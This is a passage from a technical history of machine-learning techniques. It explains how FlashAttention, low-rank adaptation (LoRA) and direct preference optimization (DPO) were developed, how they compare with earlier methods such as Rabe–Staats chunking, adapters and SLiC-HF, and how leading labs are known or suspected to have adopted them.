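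This was largely because Rabe and Staats were trying to reduce how much memory was in use at once, while Dao and colleagues were trying to reduce how much data moved to and from memory. A program can use little memory and still move the same data many times. The Google code also stored a partial result for each chunk and combined them at the end, while FlashAttention updates a single running output. For the backward pass, Rabe and Staats used a general-purpose tool that recomputes everything in a chunk. Dao and colleagues derived the gradients by hand and found that they needed to recompute only the attention weights. An appendix to *FlashAttention* describes these differences, and in the acknowledgments Dao and colleagues thank both Google researchers for discussing their algorithm.

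The third precursor was FMHA, a program in Nvidia's Apex library that carried out the whole attention calculation in one kernel. Nearly all entrants using Nvidia chips in the BERT part of MLPerf 1.1 relied on it. It handled at most 512 tokens, supported only a head dimension of 64, and ran only on the A100. It also saved little memory, because it wrote the attention matrix to main memory for use in the backward pass. Dao and colleagues started from its code and thanked its author, Young-Jun Ko, for explaining it.

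On short texts, FlashAttention was about as fast as FMHA. It was about 4% slower at 128 tokens, 8% faster at 256 and 5% faster at 512. Its advantage was that it also worked on much longer texts, up to about 64,000 tokens. Nvidia had published the running softmax four years earlier, and it had a fast fused kernel and a commercial interest in making attention fast on its chips. Yet the fastest attention code that Dao and colleagues knew of when they began still stored the full matrix, so combining the known parts was a real contribution.

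### Versions 2, 3 and 4

The first version left much of the chip's power unused. A well-tuned matrix multiplication can reach 80–90% of an A100's theoretical top speed, but FlashAttention reached only 25–40%. Version 2 roughly doubled that on the same chip, and versions 3 and 4 were designed for newer ones:

| Version | Date | Nvidia chip | Share of top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2022 | A100 | 25–40% |
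| 2 | July 2023 | A100 | 50–73% |
| 3 | July 2024 | H100 | up to 75% |
| 4 | March 2026 | B200 | up to 71% |

Dao wrote the second version alone while at Princeton and Stanford, and joined the start-up Together AI around the time version 2 was released. An A100 does matrix multiplications 16 times as fast as other arithmetic, so he removed as much of the other arithmetic as he could. For example, version 2 divides by the softmax sum once at the end instead of after every block. It also spreads a single long text across more of the chip's processing units. Within each unit, it gives each group of threads its own queries. Version 1 split the keys among these groups, which then had to write out their partial results and add them up.

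FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of top speed on the newer H100. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the problem to the exponentials in softmax. The H100 can compute only 3.9 trillion exponentials per second, about 1/256 of its rate for matrix operations. With 128-entry heads, attention needs 512 times as many matrix operations as exponentials, so the exponentials can take half as long as the matrix operations. In version 3, two groups of threads take turns, so one computes exponentials while the other multiplies matrices. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 trillion to 620–640 trillion operations per second. With other changes, it reached 740 trillion. Shah and colleagues later reported reaching up to 85% of the chip's top speed.

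The project was no longer purely academic by its third version. FlashAttention-3 lists affiliations with Colfax Research, Meta, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Princeton and Together AI, but none with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Nvidia's B200 made the imbalance worse. According to the developers' web page for *FlashAttention-4*, the B200 can do 2.25 times as many matrix operations per second as the H100, but computes exponentials no faster. By the arithmetic above, the exponentials would now take about as long as the multiplications. Version 4 therefore divides the work more finely. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated search for faster kernels, describes its separate groups of threads for loading data, computing softmax, and correcting the running output when a new largest score appears. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri et al., 2026) reports a top speed of 1,613 trillion operations per second, up to 1.3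 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network operations.

Nvidia was often the competitor to beat. When the B200 was new, FlashAttention-3 didn't run on it because Nvidia had replaced the instructions it depended on. PyTorch's developers recall that Nvidia's cuDNN library had fast attention for the new chips early on. In March 2025, Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, presented its own B200 attention kernels as running at close to cuDNN's speed.

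Nvidia also appears to have adopted techniques from FlashAttention. A March 2026 news item on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that Nvidia's teams worked with the FlashAttention developers and put some of version 4's techniques into cuDNN 9.13 and 9.14. This account is second-hand, but it fits with Nvidia employees having co-written version 3. If it is right, the comparison with cuDNN 9.13 understates the gain from version 4, because that baseline already included some of version 4's techniques.

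### How much it saved

FlashAttention may have made little difference to the largest training runs. The share of their chips' top speed that such runs achieve has varied by less than a factor of two over about six years. Tripling the speed of attention doesn't triple the speed of training, because most of a transformer's computation is large matrix multiplications that were already efficient. As developers use more chips at once, the chips also spend more time exchanging data, which offsets some of the gains from better kernels.

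The effect of FlashAttention on a training run depends mainly on the length of the text. Dao estimates the number of operations as

$$6NP+12LhN^2$$

where P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers and h the length of each token's vector. The second term is for attention scores and weighted sums. P is roughly $12Lh^2$ in a standard transformer, so the ratio of the second term to the first is about N/6h. GPT-3 had vectors of 12,288 entries and a context of 2,048 tokens, which makes the ratio about 3%. Attention took up more than 3% of the time, since it was less efficient than the other operations, but speeding it up could not have transformed the cost of training GPT-3. For a model of the same width reading 100,000 tokens, the second term would be larger than the first.

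Dao's measurements on smaller models show the same pattern. With a context of 2,048 tokens, a 2.7-billion-parameter model ran at 149 trillion operations per second on each A100 without FlashAttention, 189 trillion with version 1 and 205 trillion with version 2. At 8,192 tokens, the figures were 80, 175 and 225 trillion. Version 2 was about 38% faster than the model without FlashAttention at 2,048 tokens and 180% faster at 8,192. The formula used to calculate these speeds counts every attention score, including roughly half that a language model can skip because tokens don't attend to later ones. This inflates the speeds at 8,192 tokens more than those at 2,048, but it doesn't affect comparisons between methods at the same length.

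These results suggest that the flat trend in chip utilization is a poor measure of FlashAttention's contribution. Without it, moving from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens nearly halved the model's speed, while with FlashAttention-2 the same change caused no slowdown. A developer who used the savings to train on longer texts would have reported about the same utilization as before, but would have had a model that could handle texts four times as long. Both sides are therefore partly right, since FlashAttention did little to reduce the cost of training on short texts but greatly reduced the cost of training on long ones.

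### Use at the leading labs

Meta is one of the best-documented early adopters. The LLaMA paper of February 2023 reports using an attention implementation from Meta's xformers library, which drew on Rabe and Staats's method and took its backward pass from Dao and colleagues. PyTorch added FlashAttention in 2023, so many developers could use it without installing anything extra.

By July 2023, OpenAI's public repository for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, included an implementation of FlashAttention. Dao credits Phil Tillet with two of the main ideas in FlashAttention-2, which Tillet first used in that implementation. They are to go through the queries in the outer loop and to split a long text across processing units. The technique therefore reached OpenAI's engineers within 14 months of its publication, and they improved it. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with FlashAttention.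 The first OpenAI language model documented to use it is gpt-oss, from 2025.

The long contexts of 2023 models provide some indirect evidence that frontier developers adopted FlashAttention. GPT-4 could read about 32,000 tokens and Anthropic's Claude 100,000. At two bytes each, the attention scores for a single head would take up about 2 GB for GPT-4 and 20 GB for Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic must have avoided storing them all at once. They may have used FlashAttention or a kernel of their own, but they could also have done something simpler, such as processing a few queries at a time.

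There is little first-hand evidence about what attention code the labs had before FlashAttention's release in May 2022. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly described an internal equivalent from before then. In 2019, OpenAI published kernels for sparse attention, which computes only selected blocks of the score matrix. Dao and colleagues compared them with FlashAttention. At 1,024 tokens, OpenAI's kernel took 5.4 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes, while FlashAttention took 2.5, even though it computed the whole matrix. OpenAI may have had better private code by then. Together AI (2026) recalls that experts in 2022 thought attention was already fully optimized, but this is a company's account of its own staff's success, written four years later.

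Google's case is different because it trains on its own chips, called TPUs. Rabe and Staats ran their tests on a TPU, and in a later revision of their paper they gave this as one reason they had not seen the same speed-up as Dao and colleagues. They explained that standard attention on TPUs already balances arithmetic and memory bandwidth. For Google, the main benefit was therefore processing longer texts. On a single TPU, standard attention ran out of memory at about 65,000 tokens, whereas the chunked method could handle a million.

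Google thus had a near-equivalent five months before FlashAttention that met most of its needs on its own hardware, but it may not have used the method widely. Rabe and Staats wrote that the trick seemed to have been "simply overlooked by the community", which they probably would not have written if Google's own model builders already relied on it. OpenAI, which trained on Nvidia chips, most likely learned the method from the Stanford paper, though it could have had its own unpublished kernel. There is too little public information to tell whether Anthropic also learned it from that paper.

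## Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune a finished model, that is, to train it a little further on examples of a particular task. It leaves the model's own parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of new ones. Eight researchers at Microsoft published the method in June 2021. Unlike most researchers outside OpenAI, they could test it on GPT-3.

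### The cost of full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in the model. For each parameter, the software has to hold its current value, a gradient (which shows how changing the parameter would affect the loss) and, with the widely used Adam optimizer, two running averages of past gradient data. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) put the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 this way at 1.2 TB. Each fine-tuned version is a complete model with 175 billion parameters, which takes up 350 GB at two bytes per parameter. A company with a separate version for each of 100 customers would need 35 TB of storage.

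Edward Hu, the paper's first author, described the practical problems in an interview, *Perspectives in AI* (Sinha, 2023). Microsoft wanted to use GPT-3 in products, but putting a few examples in the prompt didn't give good enough results. Fine-tuning did, but it required at least 96 Nvidia V100 chips to start. Each checkpoint was a terabyte, and switching between fine-tuned models took about a minute.

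### How the method works

Most of a transformer's parameters are in large matrices that multiply the vectors passing through each layer. Fine-tuning changes such a matrix from $W_0$ to $W_0+\Delta W$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and builds the change from two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$. The developer chooses the rank $r$, and the constant $α$ scales the change.

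A small rank saves parameters by restricting which changes are possible. Suppose r is 1, B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1). Their product is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\\6&0&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Six numbers produce a matrix with nine entries, but every row must be a multiple of (3, 0, 1). A higher rank allows more complicated changes by adding together more matrices of this kind.

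The reduction in trainable parameters is much greater for large matrices. GPT-3's query matrix has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million parameters. At rank 4, B and A have 12,288 × 4 parameters each, for a total of 98,304, which is 1,536 times fewer.

Before training, the software fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the model starts by behaving exactly like the original. If A also started at zero, neither matrix would ever change, because the gradient for each has the other as a factor.

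Dividing by r makes it easier to try different ranks. The product BA is a sum of r simple matrices like the one above, so a higher rank would otherwise produce larger changes. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explained that the expected first update is the same for each of these matrices, so dividing by r turns their sum into an average that doesn't depend on the rank. The best learning rate (the size of each training step) therefore stays roughly the same. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and didn't change it.

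After training, the developer can calculate $W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and store the result in place of $W_0$. The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the model runs as fast as before. To switch to another task, the software subtracts the current task's $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ and adds the new task's.

A merged model can serve only one task at a time, which is inefficient when requests for different customers arrive together. The software can instead keep A and B separate from the original weights and apply the right pair to each request, though this takes some extra calculation. Thinking Machines notes that vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for running models, can do this for many adapters at once.

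### The GPT-3 experiments

Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers, and usually only to the query and value matrices. At rank 4, this gives about 19 million trainable parameters across GPT-3's 96 layers, roughly 10,000 times fewer than in the full model. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, about the size of the frozen parameters alone. The checkpoint shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB, so storing 100 customized versions took about 354 GB instead of 35 TB. Training speed rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each chip. Hu told Sinha that the team needed 24 V100s instead of 96.

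The next question was whether the smaller number of parameters made the results worse. The table shows scores on writing database queries (WikiSQL), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) and summarizing conversations (SAMSum, scored by word overlap with human summaries):

| Method | Trainable parameters | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
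| Bias terms only | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on all three tests. On WikiSQL, the differences are within the normal variation between runs, about half a point. On MultiNLI, LoRA's lead of about 2 points is far larger than the variation of 0.1 there. But training only the bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its outputs) also beat full fine-tuning on MultiNLI, by 1.5 points. The full fine-tuning run was therefore probably weaker than it could have been, so the table is stronger evidence that LoRA worked well than that it outperformed full fine-tuning.

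With LoRA on the query and value matrices, raising the rank from 1 to 64 only increased the WikiSQL score from 73.4 to 73.5. Hu and colleagues warned that a small rank wouldn't work as well for every task. They expected that retraining the whole model could outperform LoRA with a small rank if the new task were in a different language from the pre-training data.

### Precursors at Google, Uber and Facebook

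The idea of freezing a model and training a small addition predates LoRA by two years. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, most of them at Google, inserted small trainable layers called adapters between the existing layers of BERT. On GLUE, a set of language tests, this came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning while adding only 3.6% of the model's parameter count per task.

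Adapter layers solved the storage problem but slowed the model down, because the chip has to run them in sequence with the original layers. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on a medium-sized GPT-2 model. For a single request of 128 tokens, adapters raised the running time from 19.8 milliseconds to 23.9–25.8, an increase of 21–30%. The delay was only 2–3% when the model processed 32 longer requests together, but collecting that many would often take too long for a product that answers people as they type. Microsoft's team had tried adapters on GPT-3 and rejected them because of the delay. It had also tried prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors placed before the prompt, but this performed worse than full fine-tuning.

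The reason to expect that a low rank would be enough came from research on "intrinsic dimension". Researchers at Uber introduced a way to measure this in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They trained a network by adjusting only d numbers, which a fixed random matrix P converted into changes to all D of its parameters:

$$\theta^{(D)}=\theta_0^{(D)}+P\,\theta^{(d)}$$

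They then increased d until the network could solve the problem. In one toy problem, 10 numbers were enough. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta at Facebook applied the idea to pre-trained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They found that fine-tuning needs very few dimensions, and that larger models tend to need fewer.

These results don't directly imply that LoRA will work, because a change confined to a few dimensions of the full parameter space need not have a low rank in each matrix. Hu and colleagues presented low rank as a hypothesis inspired by these results. Others had already built networks with low-rank matrices from the start, but Hu and colleagues knew of no earlier work that adapted a frozen model to new tasks by adding a low-rank change. Their contribution was therefore a new combination of known techniques,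 much like FlashAttention.

### Microsoft's access to GPT-3

LoRA is a weaker example of adoption from outside than rotary embeddings or FlashAttention, because Microsoft had access to GPT-3 that no university group could get. OpenAI (2020) announced in September 2020 that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in its products and services as part of a multiyear partnership. Microsoft (2020) described the licence as exclusive.

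This access to GPT-3 gave Hu's team both its problem, the difficulty of running the model in products, and its most impressive test. According to the episode notes to Near Horizon's *Edward Hu on Inventing LoRA, MuTransfer & The Compute Revolution*, Hu invented LoRA at Microsoft in 2021 "while collaborating with OpenAI". A university group could still have invented the method, since LoRA also worked on GPT-2 and on RoBERTa, which has a version with only 125 million parameters. But fine-tuning models of that size is cheap, so the group would have had less reason to look for an alternative and weaker evidence to offer a leading lab.

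Hu's account suggests that OpenAI had no better method to offer Microsoft when the work began, though the two companies could have shared unpublished ideas. Microsoft's engineers were struggling with OpenAI's model and turned to adapters and prefix tuning from the published literature. If OpenAI had already had something like LoRA, it would have had good reason to share it with them. This evidence is weak because it rests on one person's recollection two years later, and companies don't tell their partners everything.

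### How close LoRA comes to full fine-tuning

Where a leading lab is likely to use LoRA depends partly on how much the method reduces quality. A company that sells fine-tuning to thousands of customers may accept slightly worse results for much lower costs, but a lab training its best model has less reason to accept that tradeoff.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, carried out the best-known early test that found a clear loss. They trained Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on code and mathematics, in two ways. In continued pre-training, the model read up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text or code. In instruction tuning, it learned from question-and-answer sets of 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They tried ranks of 16, 64 and 256, applied LoRA to all the main matrices and searched for the best learning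 rate for each method. These were the best scores on short programming problems and grade-school mathematics:

| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pre-training | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematics, continued pre-training | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 64.2% | 63.4% |

With 20 billion tokens of code, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning had done with 4 billion. In instruction tuning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning, but for code it needed an unusually high rank to do so. At the more common ranks of 16 and 64, it scored only 35.8% and 41.7% after four passes through the data. Biderman and colleagues also found that the changes full fine-tuning made had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than in a typical LoRA setup. This counts against the original hypothesis, at least for tasks harder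 than those of 2021.

Models trained with LoRA also kept more of their earlier abilities than fully fine-tuned models did. After continued pre-training on code, LoRA at rank 256 averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and general knowledge, compared with 54.5% for full fine-tuning. Some of this difference arose because LoRA learned less from the training. But in instruction tuning on code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming test and still forgot less.

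Thinking Machines reached a more favourable conclusion in 2025. The lead author, John Schulman, had earlier introduced PPO at OpenAI. The experiments covered Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, with the learning rate tuned separately in each case, and mainly measured loss rather than scores on a few tests. On small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA with a high enough rank learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and ended with about the same loss. At lower ranks, it kept pace at first and then fell behind, apparently because it had run out of capacity.

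The choice of layers and the learning rate were especially important. Hu and colleagues had applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, and many people had copied them, but most of a model's parameters are in the feed-forward layers. Thinking Machines found that an adapter on the feed-forward layers did better than one on the attention layers with about the same number of parameters. The best learning rate was about 10 times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, so anyone who reused the settings from full fine-tuning would have made LoRA look worse than it was.

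The two sets of results mostly agree, since Thinking Machines also expects LoRA to fall behind on very large datasets. It cites research showing that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorizing text takes at most about 1 bit per token. At rank 256, an adapter for Llama 2 7B has about 640 million parameters, enough to store roughly 1.3 billion bits. The 20 billion tokens of continued pre-training could contain far more. By the same estimate, the rank-16 adapter can store about 80 million bits, which should have been enough for a code dataset of 73 million tokens, yet the adapter did much worse than full fine-tuning. Capacity therefore explains only part of the gap, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that it can't yet predict accurately when LoRA will match full fine-tuning.

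In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning, using a way of centring rewards similar to DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the rewards contain. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems and learned only whether each answer was right, a total of about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million parameters. A survey, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), also cites work in which RLHF with LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning.

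Later studies suggest that a small gap remains between LoRA and full fine-tuning in supervised training. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared the two methods on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers worked at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers, and used 5,000 examples from each of four customers' datasets. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. On a model with 235 billion parameters, the two methods' losses differed by at most 0.016. Models had drafted the training examples and revised them until they passed an automatic check, which may have made the examples easier to learn than text written by people.

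*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that repeated each experiment with 10 to 20 random seeds and found LoRA 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. The comparison also found that earlier reports of equal performance often used the same data to pick the best checkpoint and to report results, and rarely included tests of statistical significance.

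LoRA saves less computation than memory. Training a matrix normally takes three multiplications of similar size: one to run the model forward, one to pass gradients back to earlier layers and one to find the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the third with a much smaller computation, so each training step takes slightly more than two-thirds as much computation, but training may need more steps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that, in a test on a small Qwen3 model, LoRA needed 13% more steps at rank 64 and 56% more at rank 8. Total computation fell by only 15% and 5%, respectively. These figures come from single runs, but they show why a lab with plenty of memory might not use LoRA.

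### Customer services and flagship models

The clearest evidence of adoption comes from services that let customers fine-tune a leading lab's model. Microsoft writes in its Azure documentation, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, that it uses LoRA to fine-tune models. The supported models include OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview. The practice goes back to at least May 2024, when a Microsoft forum moderator, santoshkc (2024), described it to a customer in *What fine tune method is used under the fine-tune API for gpt-3.5*. These sources don't establish which method OpenAI uses in its own fine-tuning service.

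Google's documentation explicitly mentions LoRA only for other developers' models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* offers a choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning for models such as Llama 3.1, and describes full fine-tuning as having "higher quality potential". For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google Cloud lets customers choose an "adapter size" of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. This is probably LoRA, because the numbers look like LoRA ranks. It is not certain, because Google's own adapter layers from 2019 also have an adjustable size, and Google Cloud uses "adapter tuning" for parameter-efficient tuning in general.

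Apple has used LoRA in models it ships to the public. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes how Apple compressed its on-device and server models and then trained LoRA adapters to recover some of the lost quality. For the server model, Apple also moved the most important part of each adapted matrix into the adapter before compression to keep that part intact. Apple is not a leading lab, but its use of LoRA shows that developers can build the technique into their main models as well as offer it to customers.

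No public document shows Anthropic, OpenAI or Google using LoRA to train a flagship model. They need it less for these models because they have enough chips for full fine-tuning and serve the same model to everyone, so they don't need thousands of small checkpoints. They would lose the least by using LoRA for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines predicted that it could reproduce the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which involved 5.3 million answers.

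LoRA's use is documented in services built on OpenAI's models and probably extends to Google's service for Gemini, but its role in training flagship models is unknown. Google had a nearly equivalent technique, adapter layers, two years earlier, although it made models slower. OpenAI may have lacked the idea, but LoRA came from its closest partner and used OpenAI's own model, so the case provides little evidence about what a leading lab can learn from researchers without such access.

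## Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's preferences without a reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF with PPO uses four networks, of which DPO keeps only the model being trained and the reference model. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of new answers generated during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived the method at Stanford University in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), starting from the same objective that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

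### From the RLHF objective to a simple loss

RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over the answers y that it writes to a prompt x:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For any reward function, there is an exact formula for the best possible model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

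The optimal model's probability for each answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To check the formula, solve it for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

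Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 0.5, the best model gives the first answer a probability of 88%. With β at 1, the penalty is stronger and that probability falls to 73%.

Developers can't use this formula directly, because Z(x) has a term for every possible answer. A vocabulary of 37,000 tokens allows more than $10^{45}$ ten-token answers. RLHF instead uses reinforcement learning to approach the best model gradually.

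Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction, to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how people choose, which also underlies OpenAI's loss for reward models. It gives the probability that someone prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as

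$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters here. The two answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that the software can compute. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

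$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, with β times a log-ratio replacing each score. The language model therefore acts as its own reward model, and training it on the preferences takes one stage instead of two.

### One training pair in numbers

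Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the model is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The natural logarithms of these ratios are +2 and −1, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The function σ turns this into a probability of 57%, and the loss is about 0.55. Before training, the model was identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios were 0, the probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

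The gradient shows how a training step changes the model. If $\hat r$ stands for β times an answer's log-ratio, the gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Gradient descent raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If a step changes the log-ratios from +2 and −1 to +2.1 and −1.2, the margin rises from 0.3 to 0.33 and the loss falls from 0.554 to 0.542.

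The factor σ(…) determines how much each pair counts. In the example it is σ(−0.3), or 0.43. If the model ranked the two answers wrongly, with a margin of −0.3, the factor would be 0.57. With a margin of 3, it would be only 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model's output could break down.

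### The Stanford experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) had to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier produced the preferences, so the researchers could measure the true reward exactly. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward for any given distance from the reference model. It even beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. Since both methods have the same objective, this suggests that PPO was not optimizing it very well.

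In the second task, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Both figures are for a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's results got much worse, while DPO's declined less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the original summaries and PPO won 26%.

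People who compared the two methods' Reddit summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 54% of the time when the prompt asked it to consider conciseness, but only 47% with a simpler prompt. DPO's lead in summarization was therefore small enough that changing GPT-4's prompt reversed it.

For dialogue, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on 170,000 conversations published by Anthropic. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO was the only method that needed little computation and still beat the preferred answers in the dataset. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and letting a reward model pick the best, which is far too slow for most products. The PPO model that the team found online did no better than the original Pythia model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO.

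These results showed that a much simpler method could compete with PPO on small models. They couldn't show whether it would work on a model the size of GPT-3 or beat PPO tuned by the OpenAI engineers who had developed PPO. The experiments also relied on data that leading labs had released, with summarization preferences from OpenAI and dialogues from Anthropic.

### Earlier work and Google's SLiC-HF

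The formula for the best model predates DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues cite four earlier works for it. Penalizing a system for moving away from a reference is an old idea in control theory. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) traces it to papers from 2007 and 2012 and describes its later use in language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) sets out DPO's objective a year before the Stanford paper and cites 2017 work that used it for language models. The Stanford team's main contribution was to solve the formula for the reward and notice that Z(x) cancels when two answers are compared.

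Google had a similar method in the same month. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted a technique that the company's researchers had first used to make a model favour outputs similar to a reference text. The new version used human preferences instead, with the loss

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)$$

The first part trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one by a margin δ. When δ is 1, as in Google's experiments, a pair stops contributing to this part once the preferred answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. The second part rewards the model for still giving a high probability to a good example answer, $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which keeps the model close to where it started.

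DPO's loss compares how much each answer's probability has changed from the reference model, while SLiC-HF's compares the probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference model considers the preferred answer a thousand times less likely than the rejected one, perhaps because it is longer. SLiC-HF pushes the model to make the preferred answer the more likely one. Under DPO, making it only a hundred times less likely already counts as progress. However, SLiC-HF doesn't need to keep a reference model in memory.

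Google tried its loss both on existing preference pairs, as DPO does, and on new answers that a separate ranking model had compared. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model also judged the results:

| Training of a 770-million-parameter model | Wins against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| Example summaries only | 45.0% |
| SLiC-HF on existing preference pairs | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF on new answers, ranked by a model | 86.2% |

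The simpler version did nearly as well, but its summaries kept getting longer throughout training. Zhao and colleagues recommended it for quick experiments.

Human judges preferred summaries from the version with the ranking model to those from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. SLiC-HF's summaries were slightly longer, and the two systems were about equal once the researchers controlled for length. SLiC-HF needed a quarter as much memory for parameters during training as PPO. Google therefore had a near-equivalent to DPO, and knew its practical advantages, by the time the Stanford paper came out.

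### Meta's use of DPO in Llama

Meta has published the most detailed account of DPO in a large model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. The paper reports that Meta also tried PPO, but that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. It gives no figures for this comparison.

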